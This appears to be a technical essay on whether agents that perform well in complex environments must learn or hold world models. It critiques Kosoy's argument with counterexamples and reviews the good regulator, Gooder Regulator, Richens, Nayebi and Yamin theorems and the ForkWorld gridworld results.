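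The counting bound doesn't depend on who is right about this, because the policy's description only has to be shorter than the environment's, not as short as possible. A network with 175 billion parameters (the size of GPT-3) at 16 bits each can't hold more than 2.8 trillion bits, however it was trained. If it succeeds in an environment that takes 3 trillion bits to describe, it must also succeed in about $2^{200\text{ billion}}$ environments, ignoring the comparatively few bits for $r$, $\varepsilon$, $n$ and $c$.

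The training run often puts a tighter upper limit on a network's complexity than the network's size does. Anyone who has the training code, the data and the random seed can reproduce the finished network, so its complexity is at most their combined length plus a constant. If the data take up one gigabyte, the network contains at most about 8 billion bits plus the length of the code and the seed, even if it has room for trillions. It can't have stored random details that were absent from the data. But if the data cover 100 blocks of the example, a table of those 100 targets gets a perfect score in training and fails only when the agent reaches block 101.

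## Why sharing an optimal policy need not involve learning

In the last step, Kosoy infers from an infinite family of environments that $\pi^*$ is a reinforcement learning algorithm. This follows from the behavioural definition of learning, but that definition doesn't require the policy to use its observations, and a policy that ignores them can also have an infinite family.

The two counterexamples below, the repair and the final theorem are original. Several published papers already assume the condition that the argument lacks.

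### A constant policy that is optimal everywhere

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it plays 0 and no reward when it plays 1, whatever it observes. Its observations are an infinite sequence of coin tosses fixed in advance, so with probability 1 no program computes the environment. But the reward is computable, and "always play 0" has zero regret at every discount factor. All of Kosoy's premises hold, and so do those of the repaired theorem, for any regret bound.

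Because observations don't affect the reward, "always play 0" is optimal in every environment, so the shared family is as large as possible. This policy counts as learning the class only in the trivial sense that there is nothing to learn.

The real world is full of detail like this. The pattern of fallen leaves under a tree would take a huge number of bits to record, but a worm that eats whichever leaf it meets doesn't need to know the pattern. The count in bits has the same weakness, because it counts environments separately even when they differ only in details the policy ignores.

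So a large family of environments that share an optimal policy can be a sign that the agent has little to find out. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme case in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent is optimal for every goal it has to reach on its next step, one can infer nothing from its policy about any of the environment's transition probabilities. To reach a given state, the agent picks the action most likely to lead there. If it has two actions, it makes the same choice whether their probabilities of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

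Nayebi explicitly guards against constant policies. In Nayebi's framework, an agent bets on whether an event will happen. If the event almost always happens, an agent that always bets "yes" does well without predicting anything. The theorems therefore assume that the tests include enough events that are clearly likely and enough that are clearly unlikely. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

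### A cave that the policy never enters

The other counterexample works even in a computable environment. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it finds food and earns 1. If it goes right, it enters a cave, sees a dark or light wall, and earns nothing. After either choice, it is back at the fork for the next step. In $\mu$ the wall is always dark, so a few lines of code compute $\mu$. The policy "always go left" is optimal.

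Each infinite sequence of bits defines an environment that differs from the original only in the cave, where the wall is light on step $n$ if the $n$th bit is 1 and dark otherwise. Going left still earns 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so "always go left" is optimal in all of these uncountably many environments. An agent following this policy never sees the wall in any of them.

The same thing can happen with any deterministic policy, because it never meets a history that contains an action it wouldn't take. Let $\nu$ behave like $\mu$ as long as the agent does what $\pi^*$ would do. After any other action, $\nu$ can behave differently, provided this doesn't raise the highest attainable reward. Then $\pi^*$ earns the same in both environments, so

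$$\mathrm{Reg}_\nu^{\pi^*}(\gamma) \le \mathrm{Reg}_\mu^{\pi^*}(\gamma).$$

If coin tosses determine the colours of the walls in $\mu$ itself, $\mu$ is uncomputable and Kosoy's premises hold, but the policy still never encounters the uncomputable details. A policy that tried every action now and then would see the walls but still have no reason to respond to them.

### Counting only what the policy experiences

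One way to exclude the cave is to count distinct experiences instead of environments. The experience of $\pi^*$ in $\nu$ is the probability of each finite history when $\pi^*$ acts in $\nu$. If nothing is random, it is a single infinite history. Changing the walls of the cave doesn't affect the experience of "always go left", so the environments that differ only in their walls now count as one.

The premise must also change to require that the experience of $\pi^*$ in $\mu$ be uncomputable, because an uncomputable $\mu$ is no longer enough. The other assumptions of the repaired theorem, including the regret bound, stay the same.

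The closed-set proof then works for experiences, once we show that a program can rule out any small closed region of experiences that no member of the family produces. Since $\pi^*$ is computable, the program can work out which environments would produce an experience in that region. If none of them belongs to the family, the regions of environments excluded in the original proof cover them all, and by compactness finitely many of those regions are enough. The program will therefore eventually find a finite cover and rule out the region of experiences.

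An isolated experience must therefore be computable. The experience in $\mu$ isn't computable, so it isn't isolated, and $\pi^*$ has infinitely many different courses of experience within its family.

This repair only partly works, because the agent that always plays 0 while watching coin tosses has a different experience for each sequence of tosses but does the same thing every time.

### The missing condition

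A family of environments rules out constant policies only if some of its environments require different actions after the same history. The difference must also matter for long enough to affect the regret. If two environments differ only in which first action is best, and a wrong first action has no later effect, one fixed sequence of actions can have vanishing regret in both.

Let $\alpha$ be a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Two environments $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ conflict if there is some $c > 0$ such that, for every $\alpha$ and every $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

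$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\nu_1}^{\alpha}(\gamma) + \mathrm{Reg}_{\nu_2}^{\alpha}(\gamma) \ge c.$$

No fixed sequence of actions can then have vanishing regret in both environments. A policy that succeeds in both has to act differently in each, and it can distinguish them only by its observations.

The block example meets this condition. Any sequence of targets can be paired with a second sequence that has every 0 and 1 swapped. Each action is right in exactly one of these two environments, so the regrets of any fixed sequence of actions add up to 1. For the policy that repeats the last target, the regrets add up to at most about 0.025 at $\gamma = 0.9999$. The agent has seen nothing on the first step, so it must be wrong in one of the two environments, but afterwards it can use what it sees.

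Even if two environments have different best actions, one action may be nearly optimal in both. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) point this out in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* and therefore require the two sets of nearly optimal actions to be disjoint. With more than two environments, every pair may share a nearly optimal action even though no action is nearly optimal in all of them. For example, the nearly optimal actions could be {1, 2} in one environment, {2, 3} in another and {1, 3} in a third.

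Uncertainty about the environment isn't enough to require learning either. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) considers agents that can't tell which hidden state they are in. Such an agent can still earn as much reward as one that sees the state, if the same action is best in every state that fits its observations.

Richens and Everitt (2024) make the conflict an explicit assumption in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They assume that at least one change to the environment alters the optimal policy, which they call "domain dependence", to exclude tasks where adapting is trivial.

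In machine learning, the same problem comes up when researchers train a network on many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) calls tasks "mutually-exclusive" if no single model can solve them all without looking at the examples that come with each task. In image classification, researchers usually arrange this by shuffling the labels. A picture of a dog might have label 1 in one task and label 3 in another, so the network has to look at the examples. If dogs always have label 1, the network can memorise that and ignore the examples.

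Tasks conflict only if they require different outputs for the same input. *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (2024) gives an example in which each task has a separate range of inputs. The tasks follow different rules, but one continuous function fits them all because the task can be identified from the input.

### Is a thermostat a learner?

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20°C and off above it also meets the condition. Different weather requires heating at different times, so a fixed timetable would fail in most winters. The thermostat does well in an enormous range of winters, so by the behavioural definition it learns them. But it only applies a fixed rule that sets a switch according to the current temperature reading. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* uses the thermostat as a central example of a system that does no search.

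The repeating policy in the block example is no more sophisticated. It maps the latest observation to an action and needs nothing earlier.

Yin and colleagues have a criterion that separates such reflexes from policies that use past data. A model shows "complete memorization" if its answer, given the current input, carries no information about the examples that came with the task. Applied to policies, the criterion for a reflex becomes

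$$I(a_n;\, \text{earlier history} \mid o_{n-1}) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. It is zero for the thermostat and for the repeating policy, so by this stricter standard neither of them learns.

A reflex fails if environments call for different actions after the same *observation*. Suppose the block environment shows each target only once, after the first step of the block, and a blank after every other step. The latest observation is then blank or missing on all but 100 of the first 5,050 steps. A rule that uses only the step number and the latest observation has to guess on those 4,950 steps, so with random targets it is wrong about 2,475 times on average. A policy that stores the last target it saw is wrong about 50 times. Its action carries one bit of information about the past whenever the latest observation is a blank.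 Yamin and colleagues prove a general result of this kind about what an agent's memory must contain.

The equivalent test for the thermostat is to swap its wires so that "on" cools the room. At 15°C, the correct output is normally "on", but after the swap it is "off". The thermostat still outputs "on", so the room gets colder. Richens and Everitt describe agents as systems that would change their behaviour if they knew their actions had different consequences, but the thermostat has no way to find out that the consequences have changed.

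A slightly better device could compare each reading with the previous one and reverse its rule if the temperature had moved the wrong way. One could call that a longer reflex. Every policy is a fixed rule from histories to actions, so the difference between a reflex and a learner is how much of the history affects the next action. One can reasonably say that a thermostat learns in the behavioural sense, but that implies nothing about memory.

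### Failures outside the family

A policy that does use its past can still handle a much narrower family than one might expect. David Matolcsi, who wrote *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, gives several examples. One is the policy mentioned earlier that plays the worse of two actions until its observations stop alternating. In the least favourable bandit, its expected regret is

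$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/2},$$

or about 0.0002 at $\gamma = 0.9999$. If the observations alternate forever, the regret is 1.

An agent can still fail when the observations are slightly noisy. Another of Matolcsi's policies plays the worse action whenever the history roughly alternates, meaning that among the first $n$ observations, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most $\sqrt n$ and at most $\sqrt n$ pairs of neighbours are equal. In 10,000 observations, this allows 100 equal pairs. Coin tosses would produce about 5,000, so the policy still does well in bandits.

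Training for a broader class leaves a similar problem. The class of communicating POMDPs with finitely many states includes an environment that alternates, so a policy that learns this class has to handle alternation. But suppose the observation is 1 when the step number is square-free, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it, and 0 otherwise. The sequence begins 1110111001. A few lines of code can produce it, but every environment in the class makes a long stretch of it very unlikely. A policy can therefore play the worse action as long as its observations match this sequence, and still have vanishing regret throughout the class.

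Kosoy's argument has the same limitation. Suppose the first target in the block example is 1, and consider the policy "repeat the last target, but play 0 forever if the first target was 0". In $\mu$ it does what the repeating policy does, so selection in $\mu$ can't distinguish them. This policy succeeds for every sequence of targets that starts with 1, which is an uncountable family, but fails for almost every sequence that starts with 0. The closed-set proof shows that the family contains environments very close to $\mu$, but gives no guarantee about environments that differ from $\mu$ early on. Selection across varied environments or a preference for shorter policies could remove the clause about the first target being 0.

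Choosing the Bayes-optimal policy doesn't always help. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the agent loses 1 whenever it plays Y and 10 whenever it observes a 1, and its actions don't affect what it observes. The observations spell out a promise in Morse code that if the agent plays Y until turn 1,000, it will then see 1,000 zeros. The zeros never come, and a new message repeats the promise for turn 10,000. If the prior gives enough weight to such promises being true, complying is optimal. Matolcsi calculates that the agent keeps complying until about turn $\ln 5 / (9(1-\gamma))$. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ that is about 1,800 turns, which make up 16% of the total discounted weight. The class contains no traps, but it doesn't contain the environment that produces the false promises.

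The example needs an unusual prior. In pure prediction, an agent whose prior favours short programs is known to do better. If every second bit of a sequence is 0, the agent will learn this even if the other bits follow no computable pattern.

An infra-Bayesian learner would avoid some of these failures, which is one reason to care about Kosoy's question of whether $\pi^*$ must be one. Suppose again that playing the worse action loses 1 and observing a 1 loses 10. Suppose also that the agent has to learn the law that the observation is 0 at every step divisible by 4 or 9, with all other steps left to Murphy. Murphy could trigger the bad behaviour by showing the square-free sequence, which would increase the agent's loss by 1 per step. That sequence has slightly fewer 1s than the law allows, but this would reduce the loss by only about 0.59 per step. Murphy could therefore increase the agent's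 loss overall, so a policy with this flaw has high regret under the law and doesn't count as having learned it. If observing a 1 lost 20 instead, Murphy would no longer gain by showing the sequence, and the agent would need to learn a more detailed law to rule out the flaw.

Matolcsi still sees a gap. An agent may have learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, but if enough good things happen that its laws can't explain, the theory no longer guarantees that it will avoid the stove. One commenter replied that touching the stove is just exploration, which every learner needs. Matolcsi answered that the stove had already burned this agent many times. The commenter then suggested requiring the agent to converge to policies that remain optimal under slight noise, but withdrew the idea because a law and a more specific version of it can both be true, and in general no policy is optimal for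 both. The commenter tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never rule out a hidden benefit.

### The strongest version that survives

The strongest version replaces Kosoy's premise that $\mu$ is uncomputable with a condition on which actions work in $\mu$. Assume that the environments and $\pi^*$ are deterministic, the sets of actions and observations are finite, and $\pi^*$, $r$ and the regret bound $f$ are computable. Suppose also that $\pi^*$ meets the bound in $\mu$, but no computable sequence of actions fixed in advance does. Then the actions of $\pi^*$ depend on its observations, and $\pi^*$ follows infinitely many different courses of action within its shared family.

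If $\pi^*$ ignored its observations, it would play a computable fixed sequence, and by assumption no such sequence meets the bound. The actions it takes in $\mu$ can't form a computable sequence either. If they did, an agent could play that sequence while ignoring its observations and collect the same rewards, because $\mu$ is deterministic. The closed-set proof, with courses of action in place of environments, then shows that this course of action isn't isolated, so there are infinitely many others.

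Both counterexamples fail the new condition, because "always play 0" and "always go left" are computable fixed sequences. The block example satisfies the condition with probability 1, since the regret of every computable sequence tends to ½ in that example. The condition implies that $\mu$ is uncomputable, because in a computable environment the actions of $\pi^*$ would form a computable sequence that meets the bound.

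The new condition comes close to assuming that the agent must respond to what it sees. The closed-set proof adds that the policy also handles infinitely many other environments in different ways. To conclude that $\pi^*$ uses more than the latest observation, one needs the stronger condition that no computable rule based only on the step number and the latest observation meets the bound. The block example with blanks satisfies this condition.

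There is also a finite version, which applies to lifetimes of $n$ steps. Let $\alpha$ now be the actions that $\pi^*$ takes in $\mu$, and let $N$ be the number of different courses of action it takes across all the environments where its regret is at most $\varepsilon$. The counting argument for environments works for courses of action too, and gives

$$N \ge 2^{\,K(\alpha) - K(\pi^*, r, \varepsilon, n) - c}.$$

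For a constant policy, $\alpha$ has a very short description and the bound implies nothing. Over 1,000 blocks of the block example, the repeating policy's actions reveal all 1,000 targets, so they take about 1,000 bits to describe. If the policy and the other three objects together take 200 bits to describe, the policy must follow at least $2^{800-c}$ different courses of action. The missing 800 bits, up to a constant, must come from its observations. If *every* course of action with regret of at most $\varepsilon$ takes 1,000 bits to describe, any successful policy with a description this short must get those missing bits by observing its environment.

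## What a successful agent must keep in memory

Even the strongest version of Kosoy's conclusion shows only that a policy's behaviour depends on its observations in many different ways, which may take little memory. For example, the policy that repeats the last target needs only one bit.

Other theorems reveal more about the agent's internals. Some describe what its memory must contain if it performs well, and others show what one could work out from its policy. They differ mainly in what they assume about the agent's tasks. The oldest proves almost nothing because its assumptions are so weak.

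### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations, but people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

The theorem involves a system, a regulator that observes the system's state and picks an action, and an outcome that depends on the state and the action. Suppose the weather is cold or mild with equal probability, and a heating controller sets the heat to high or low. The room reaches 20°C on a cold day with high heat or a mild day with low heat, 10°C on a cold day with low heat, and 30°C on a mild day with high heat.

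Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits, and is 0 if the outcome is always the same. A controller that uses high heat on cold days and low heat on mild days keeps the room at 20°C, so the entropy is 0. If it instead tosses a coin to choose between high and low heat on cold days, the room is at 10°C a quarter of the time and the entropy rises to 0.81 bits.

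The proof shows that a good regulator gains nothing by randomising. If it mixes two actions in the same state, its outcome distribution is a mixture of the distributions each action would produce alone. When those distributions differ, the mixture has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, so always taking one of the two actions would do better. If both actions lead to the same outcomes, mixing them does no harm, but Conant and Ashby count it as unnecessary complexity. The simplest good regulator therefore always takes the same action in the same state, which is all they mean by a "model" of the system.

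This is a very weak sense of "model". If the room is so well insulated that the weather has no effect on it, "always low heat" is a good regulator, and so counts as a model of the weather under the theorem. Richens and colleagues make the same complaint about constant policies. Wentworth adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that just copies the system's state to its output would also count, however complex the system is. The regulator sees the whole state directly, so it has nothing to infer. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a controller that held the room at 45°C in all weathers would score as well as one that held it at 20°C.

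A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* pointed out that a room thermostat regulates well without modelling anything. The theorem doesn't cover thermostats because it assumes a regulator that never sees the outcome. The author agreed that the theorem is of little use in practical control, but was interested in it as a toy model of optimisation.

Wentworth's first repair removes the assumption of perfect knowledge. The regulator may now see only part of the state, such as the first five bits of ten, and it maximises expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator takes the same action after any two observations that lead to the same posterior, meaning the same probability for each possible state given what the regulator has seen. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the corresponding result for regulators that minimise entropy. Neither version rules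 out a constant regulator.

### The Gooder Regulator theorem

Wentworth's main repair, now known as the Gooder Regulator theorem, makes the data arrive in two stages. The agent first sees some data and stores a summary of them. It then receives information that determines which "game" it is playing, and has to act using only the summary and this new information.

Suppose the agent watches ten tosses of a biased coin, with every possible bias equally likely before the first toss. It then hears the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the next toss comes up heads, and decides whether to buy. After $h$ heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next one is $(h+1)/12$.

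If the ticket always costs 50p, the agent needs to store only one bit, which records whether heads came up more often than tails. (After five of each, buying and not buying are equally good.) But if the price can vary, one bit is not enough. The probability of heads is 58% after six heads and 67% after seven, so at 62p the agent should buy after seven heads but not after six. With ten different prices, one between each pair of neighbouring probabilities, the agent must distinguish all eleven possible counts of heads. It never needs the order of the tosses, so it can reduce the 1,024 possible sequences to eleven memory states.

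The general proof compares two sets of early data. If they lead to the same posterior, the best response to every later game is also the same, so a summary that distinguishes them stores unnecessary information. If they lead to different posteriors, then by assumption some later game has a different best response for each, so an optimal summary must distinguish them. An optimal summary with no unnecessary information therefore corresponds one-to-one with the posterior.

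This arguably still isn't a claim about the agent's internal structure. In the coin example, an agent could store the rule "buy at any price up to 58p" instead of a count of heads. The rule carries the same information as the posterior, but nothing in the agent has to represent a coin, a bias or a probability. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* allows for this, since the theorem determines the summary only up to a relabelling.

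*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes the related point that the earlier versions constrain only the relation between a regulator's inputs and outputs. The Gooder Regulator theorem also describes something between them, but only because it assumes that the agent has a memory and that all the early data pass through it. It also assumes that storage is penalized enough for selection to remove anything superfluous, since an agent that remembers all ten tosses in order would bet just as well as one that stores only what it needs.

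### Reading a world model off a policy

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good at reaching a wide range of goals, its choices alone reveal how its environment works. They treat the agent as a black box, without assuming that it has a separate memory or that its memory is minimal.

The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out all the steps of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot is competent, its choice shows which of the two it is more likely to achieve.

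The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate how often action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Suppose we ask the agent to try the action 100 times in state $s$ and let it choose at the start between two goals: at most $k$ of the attempts lead to $s'$, or more than $k$ do. If the true probability is 0.8, an optimal agent chooses "more than $k$" for every $k$ below 80 and "at most $k$" from 80 upwards, so we can estimate the probability from the value of $k$ at which it switches.

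A real agent makes mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate $\delta$. For every goal with at most $n$ sub-goals, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. One can then recover each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.8$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.06. The bound is about the same for an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, if it meets that standard for goals of depth 1,001. Rare events can have larger errors relative to their probability. At $P = 0.001$, the first agent's error can be as large as 0.005, so it need not distinguish an event that happens once in a thousand times from one that happens six times in a thousand.

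Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, some longer than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent kept its average regret to 4%.

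The theorem establishes that such an agent's policy contains a model of its environment. The paper's claim that the agent "must have learned" this model goes further than the theorem, which concerns only one environment. Evolution or a programmer could have built that environment's transition probabilities into the agent before it took its first step. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table with the right first action for every goal would count as containing a model, because one could recover the probabilities from its entries.

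### Average regret and imperfect agents

Nayebi's theorems, published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, weaken the performance condition. They cover agents that, like those in the experiment, can do well on average but very badly at some goals. They also cover policies that choose actions probabilistically, as many trained policies do.

They rest on a lemma about the agent's bets on future events. An event's margin is the distance of its probability from ½. Regret here is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent misses. If the margin is $m$ and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability $w$, its regret is

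$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If an event has probability 0.8, the margin is 0.3 and the fraction is $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$. An agent with a regret of 0.06 makes the wrong bet with probability $0.06/0.75$, or 8%. As a check, the agent wins $0.92 \times 0.8 + 0.08 \times 0.2 = 75.2\%$ of the time, which is 6% below the best possible rate of 80%. We learn much less from bets close to a coin toss. At a margin of 0.01, an agent that always makes the wrong bet has a regret of only about 0.04.

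Applied to the either-or goals of Richens and colleagues, the lemma gives a limit on the average error of the recovered model. If we use the threshold margin of 0.3, that limit is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\bar\delta}{0.75}$$

plus a term of order $1/n$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret and $n$ is now the number of attempts in each goal. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.015, the two main terms add up to 0.04. This helps to explain why the experiment worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

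Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't see the full state. Nayebi answers this by replacing states with histories, which are everything the agent has observed and done so far. A test consists of a fixed sequence of future actions and an event that may follow, and the agent bets on whether the event will happen before the actions begin. Low average regret again implies that the agent rarely bets wrong when the event has a large margin.

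One can't recover the probabilities from these bets, though, because an optimal agent bets "yes" whether the event's probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore also lets the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. As with the ticket prices in the coin example, varying that chance reveals how likely the event is. With ten different lotteries per test and an average regret of 0.001, the root-mean-square error of the recovered probabilities is at most about 0.07.

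Two histories can end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least 0.3. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet the same way after both, so its chances of making the wrong bet in the two cases add up to 1. A wrong bet has a regret of at least 0.75, so the agent's average regret over the pair is at least $0.75/2 = 0.375$. Suppose we draw pairs of histories and tests at random, and the agent's average regret is 0.06. Then the agent can have the same memory after two such histories in at most $0.06/0.375 = 16\%$ of the draws.

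POMDP theory had already shown that an agent can act optimally if it tracks the probability of each hidden state. Nayebi showed that a successful agent *has to* store some of this information, though only the part that affects its bets. If two agents with vanishing regret both store only what the tests require, their memories are the same up to a relabelling, as when one stores the count of heads and the other stores the highest acceptable price.

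The paper also applies the result to hidden regimes, such as good and bad times, that change which bet is best. The agent's memory must then track the regime. Nayebi compares such lasting variables with features of emotion, but this is an interpretation, since the theorem would be equally true of a single stored bit.

An agent can need a memory without needing to learn about its environment. In the T-maze, for example, an agent has to remember which way the sign pointed even if it started out knowing everything else about the maze.

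### When the agent doesn't know which environment it is in

Yamin and colleagues come closest to Kosoy's question, because their agent has to perform well in several environments without being told which one it is in. Richens and Everitt also studied several environments, but their agent knows what has changed. In Yamin and colleagues' setup, each episode takes place in a single environment, chosen at the start. The agent sees its current state and its goal, but it has to infer everything else from what happens. Its action probabilities depend only on its memory and the goal.

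The theorem requires a shared bottleneck, which is a state that the agent has to pass through in two environments that demand different things of it there. In each of the two environments, two conditions must hold for the same goal:

- Every policy that comes close enough to the best possible total reward reaches the bottleneck, at a given time $t$, with probability at least $\rho$. The time may differ between the environments.
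- Some set of actions is better at the bottleneck than all others by a value gap of at least $\Delta$, and the sets for the two environments have no action in common.

The first condition ensures that the agent can't avoid the choice, as it could if the environments differed only inside a cave it never enters. The second is a version of the requirement that different environments call for different actions.

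Suppose the agent's total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum for every goal and environment. Theorem 1 then compares the agent's possible memories on reaching the bottleneck in one environment with those in the other. It measures the difference by total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem states that

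$$\mathrm{TV} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_1}\Delta} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_2}\Delta},$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the times at which the agent reaches the bottleneck in the two environments.

For example, suppose the agent always reaches the bottleneck ($\rho = 1$), the discount weight $\gamma^t$ is 0.9 in both environments, the value gap is 1 and the agent loses at most 0.05.

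1. A wrong action at the bottleneck loses at least 1, which counts as 0.9 after discounting. Since the agent loses at most 0.05 in total, it takes a wrong action with probability at most $0.05/0.9$, or 5.6%.
2. In the first environment, the agent therefore takes one of that environment's good actions at least 94.4% of the time.
3. In the second environment, all of those same actions are wrong, so the agent takes one of them at most 5.6% of the time.
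4. The goal is the same in both cases, so only a difference in memory can explain the difference in behaviour. The distance between the two distributions of memories is therefore at least $0.944 - 0.056$, or about 0.89.

Someone who initially thought both environments equally likely could then identify the right one about 94% of the time by reading the agent's memory at the bottleneck. The bound weakens as the agent's loss increases, and falls to zero at a loss of 0.45. It holds for any kind of memory, whether or not the agent keeps explicit hypotheses about where it is.

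This doesn't mean the agent has a full model of either environment, since a single bit may be enough to choose the right action. Yamin and colleagues' second theorem recovers transition probabilities from memory, but under a much stronger assumption. The memory must contain enough information to predict how well every action would do on a rich set of extra one-step goals. An agent can act almost perfectly on its actual goals without meeting this condition.

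### A gridworld with swapped controls

To illustrate the theorems, Yamin and colleagues built ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent can see the goal, which is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, but the agent can't see whether they are. The task resembles the thermostat with swapped wires, except that the goal also varies.

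A deterministic rule without memory succeeds in at most half of the cases, because for each goal it reaches the correct end under only one of the two control settings. The researchers trained six neural network designs for 5,000 episodes each and repeated the training eight times. They also trained a simple classifier to read the control setting from each network's internal activity at the fork.

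| Network | Success rate | Classifier accuracy, first visit to the fork | Classifier accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Sees the last three observations and two actions | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees observations | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees observations and actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| No memory, told the setting | 1.00 | – | – |
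| Recurrent, told the setting | 0.78 | – | – |

A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next. The network without memory did worse than a rule that commits to one arm, because the two settings taught it conflicting lessons that kept its preferences from stabilising. It often hovered at the fork or went back down the corridor until time ran out.

A recurrent network that was given the setting did no better than the others, so the recurrent networks' failures don't show that they lacked information. With only eight training runs per design, the differences between 0.75 and 0.88 mean little. The network with a window of three observations was among the most successful, though it is only a reflex that responds to three observations instead of one. That is enough here because the agent only has to see what its last move did.

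The researchers also tried to predict the result of the next move at the fork from each network's internal activity. Always guessing the most common result gave an error rate of 46% for the recurrent network that saw only observations, and using its internal activity reduced this to 17%. For the network with the window, the error rate fell from 47% to 33%, and for the network without memory it didn't fall. So among the networks not told the setting, the one with the highest success rate wasn't the one whose memory revealed most about the environment.

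The results fit the idea behind Theorem 1, but ForkWorld doesn't quite meet its conditions. On the first visit to the fork, the agent has no evidence about the controls, so its memory can't differ between the two settings. It has to try a move, and if the move takes it the wrong way, it loses about 0.04 by stepping back. Whatever it does, its average loss in one of the two settings is at least half that, which is just enough to reduce the bound to zero. On later visits the memories differ, but an agent that knew the setting would never come back to the fork, so the bottleneck condition fails. A sign in the corridor that showed the setting would fix this. The agent could then choose correctly on its first visit, but only if it remembered the sign.

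### The variety that Kosoy tries to derive

All of the later theorems begin with some kind of variety and require good performance across it.

| Theorem | Variety assumed | What the agent knows about its task |
|---|---|---|
| Gooder Regulator | Many games | The game, but only after storing its summary |
| Richens and colleagues | Many multi-step goals in one environment | The goal and the full state |
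| Nayebi, partial observation | Many bets on future observations | The bet, but not the hidden state |
| Yamin and colleagues | Two or more environments with conflicting demands | The goal and the visible state, but not the environment |
| Kosoy | None | Only what it observes |

Kosoy starts from a single environment and tries to derive other environments from its complexity. If this works, selection in one complex environment has the same effect as testing an agent in many. The repaired argument supplies infinitely many environments, but it doesn't ensure that any two of them conflict at a shared bottleneck.

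The two approaches also count losses differently. Yamin and colleagues add up discounted rewards without the factor $(1-\gamma)$, so one wrong choice can matter a lot. In Kosoy's formula, a single loss stops mattering in the slow-discount limit, so an agent could meet her standard while guessing at a bottleneck it passes only once. Her standard constrains memory only if such choices recur.

In the block example, the agent sees each target once and then only blanks. A policy that averages 50 mistakes in the first 5,050 steps is wrong on at most about 1% of the 4,950 steps where the latest observation is blank or missing. By the same reasoning as in Theorem 1, the distance between the agent's possible memories when the current target is 0 and those when it is 1 is at least 1 minus twice the error rate at each such step. Averaged over all 4,950 steps, this distance is at least about 0.98.

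ForkWorld can also be made into a single environment of this kind by running its episodes one after another forever, with coin tosses made in advance deciding whether the controls are swapped. As in the block example, each toss applies for one more episode than the toss before it, and with probability 1 no program computes the environment. A policy that remembers how "up" last worked loses a little after some of the changes, but the changes become rarer, so its regret tends to zero. A policy that forgets the setting after every episode keeps making the same mistake at the fork, so its regret doesn't tend to zero.

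Both arguments apply here. The remembering policy succeeds for every sequence of coin tosses, which gives the infinite family that Kosoy wants. It also arrives at the fork with evidence from earlier episodes, so its memory can and must differ between the two settings. If the tosses decided only the colour of the corridor walls, as in the cave, the agent would not need to remember them.

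## When evolution favours learning over fixed behaviour

The theorems so far measure an agent against the best possible agent. Under natural selection, an animal only has to do better than its rivals, but an animal that learns also has to build and feed the brain it learns with. Biologists have asked when the advantage of learning over inherited behaviour outweighs this burden, and have tested their answers by breeding fruit flies.

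### Regular within a lifetime, different between generations

If the environment never changes, a good inherited preference is enough and learning only lowers fitness. *On the Evolution of Learning* points out that a completely unpredictable environment doesn't favour learning either, because past conditions carry no information about future ones.

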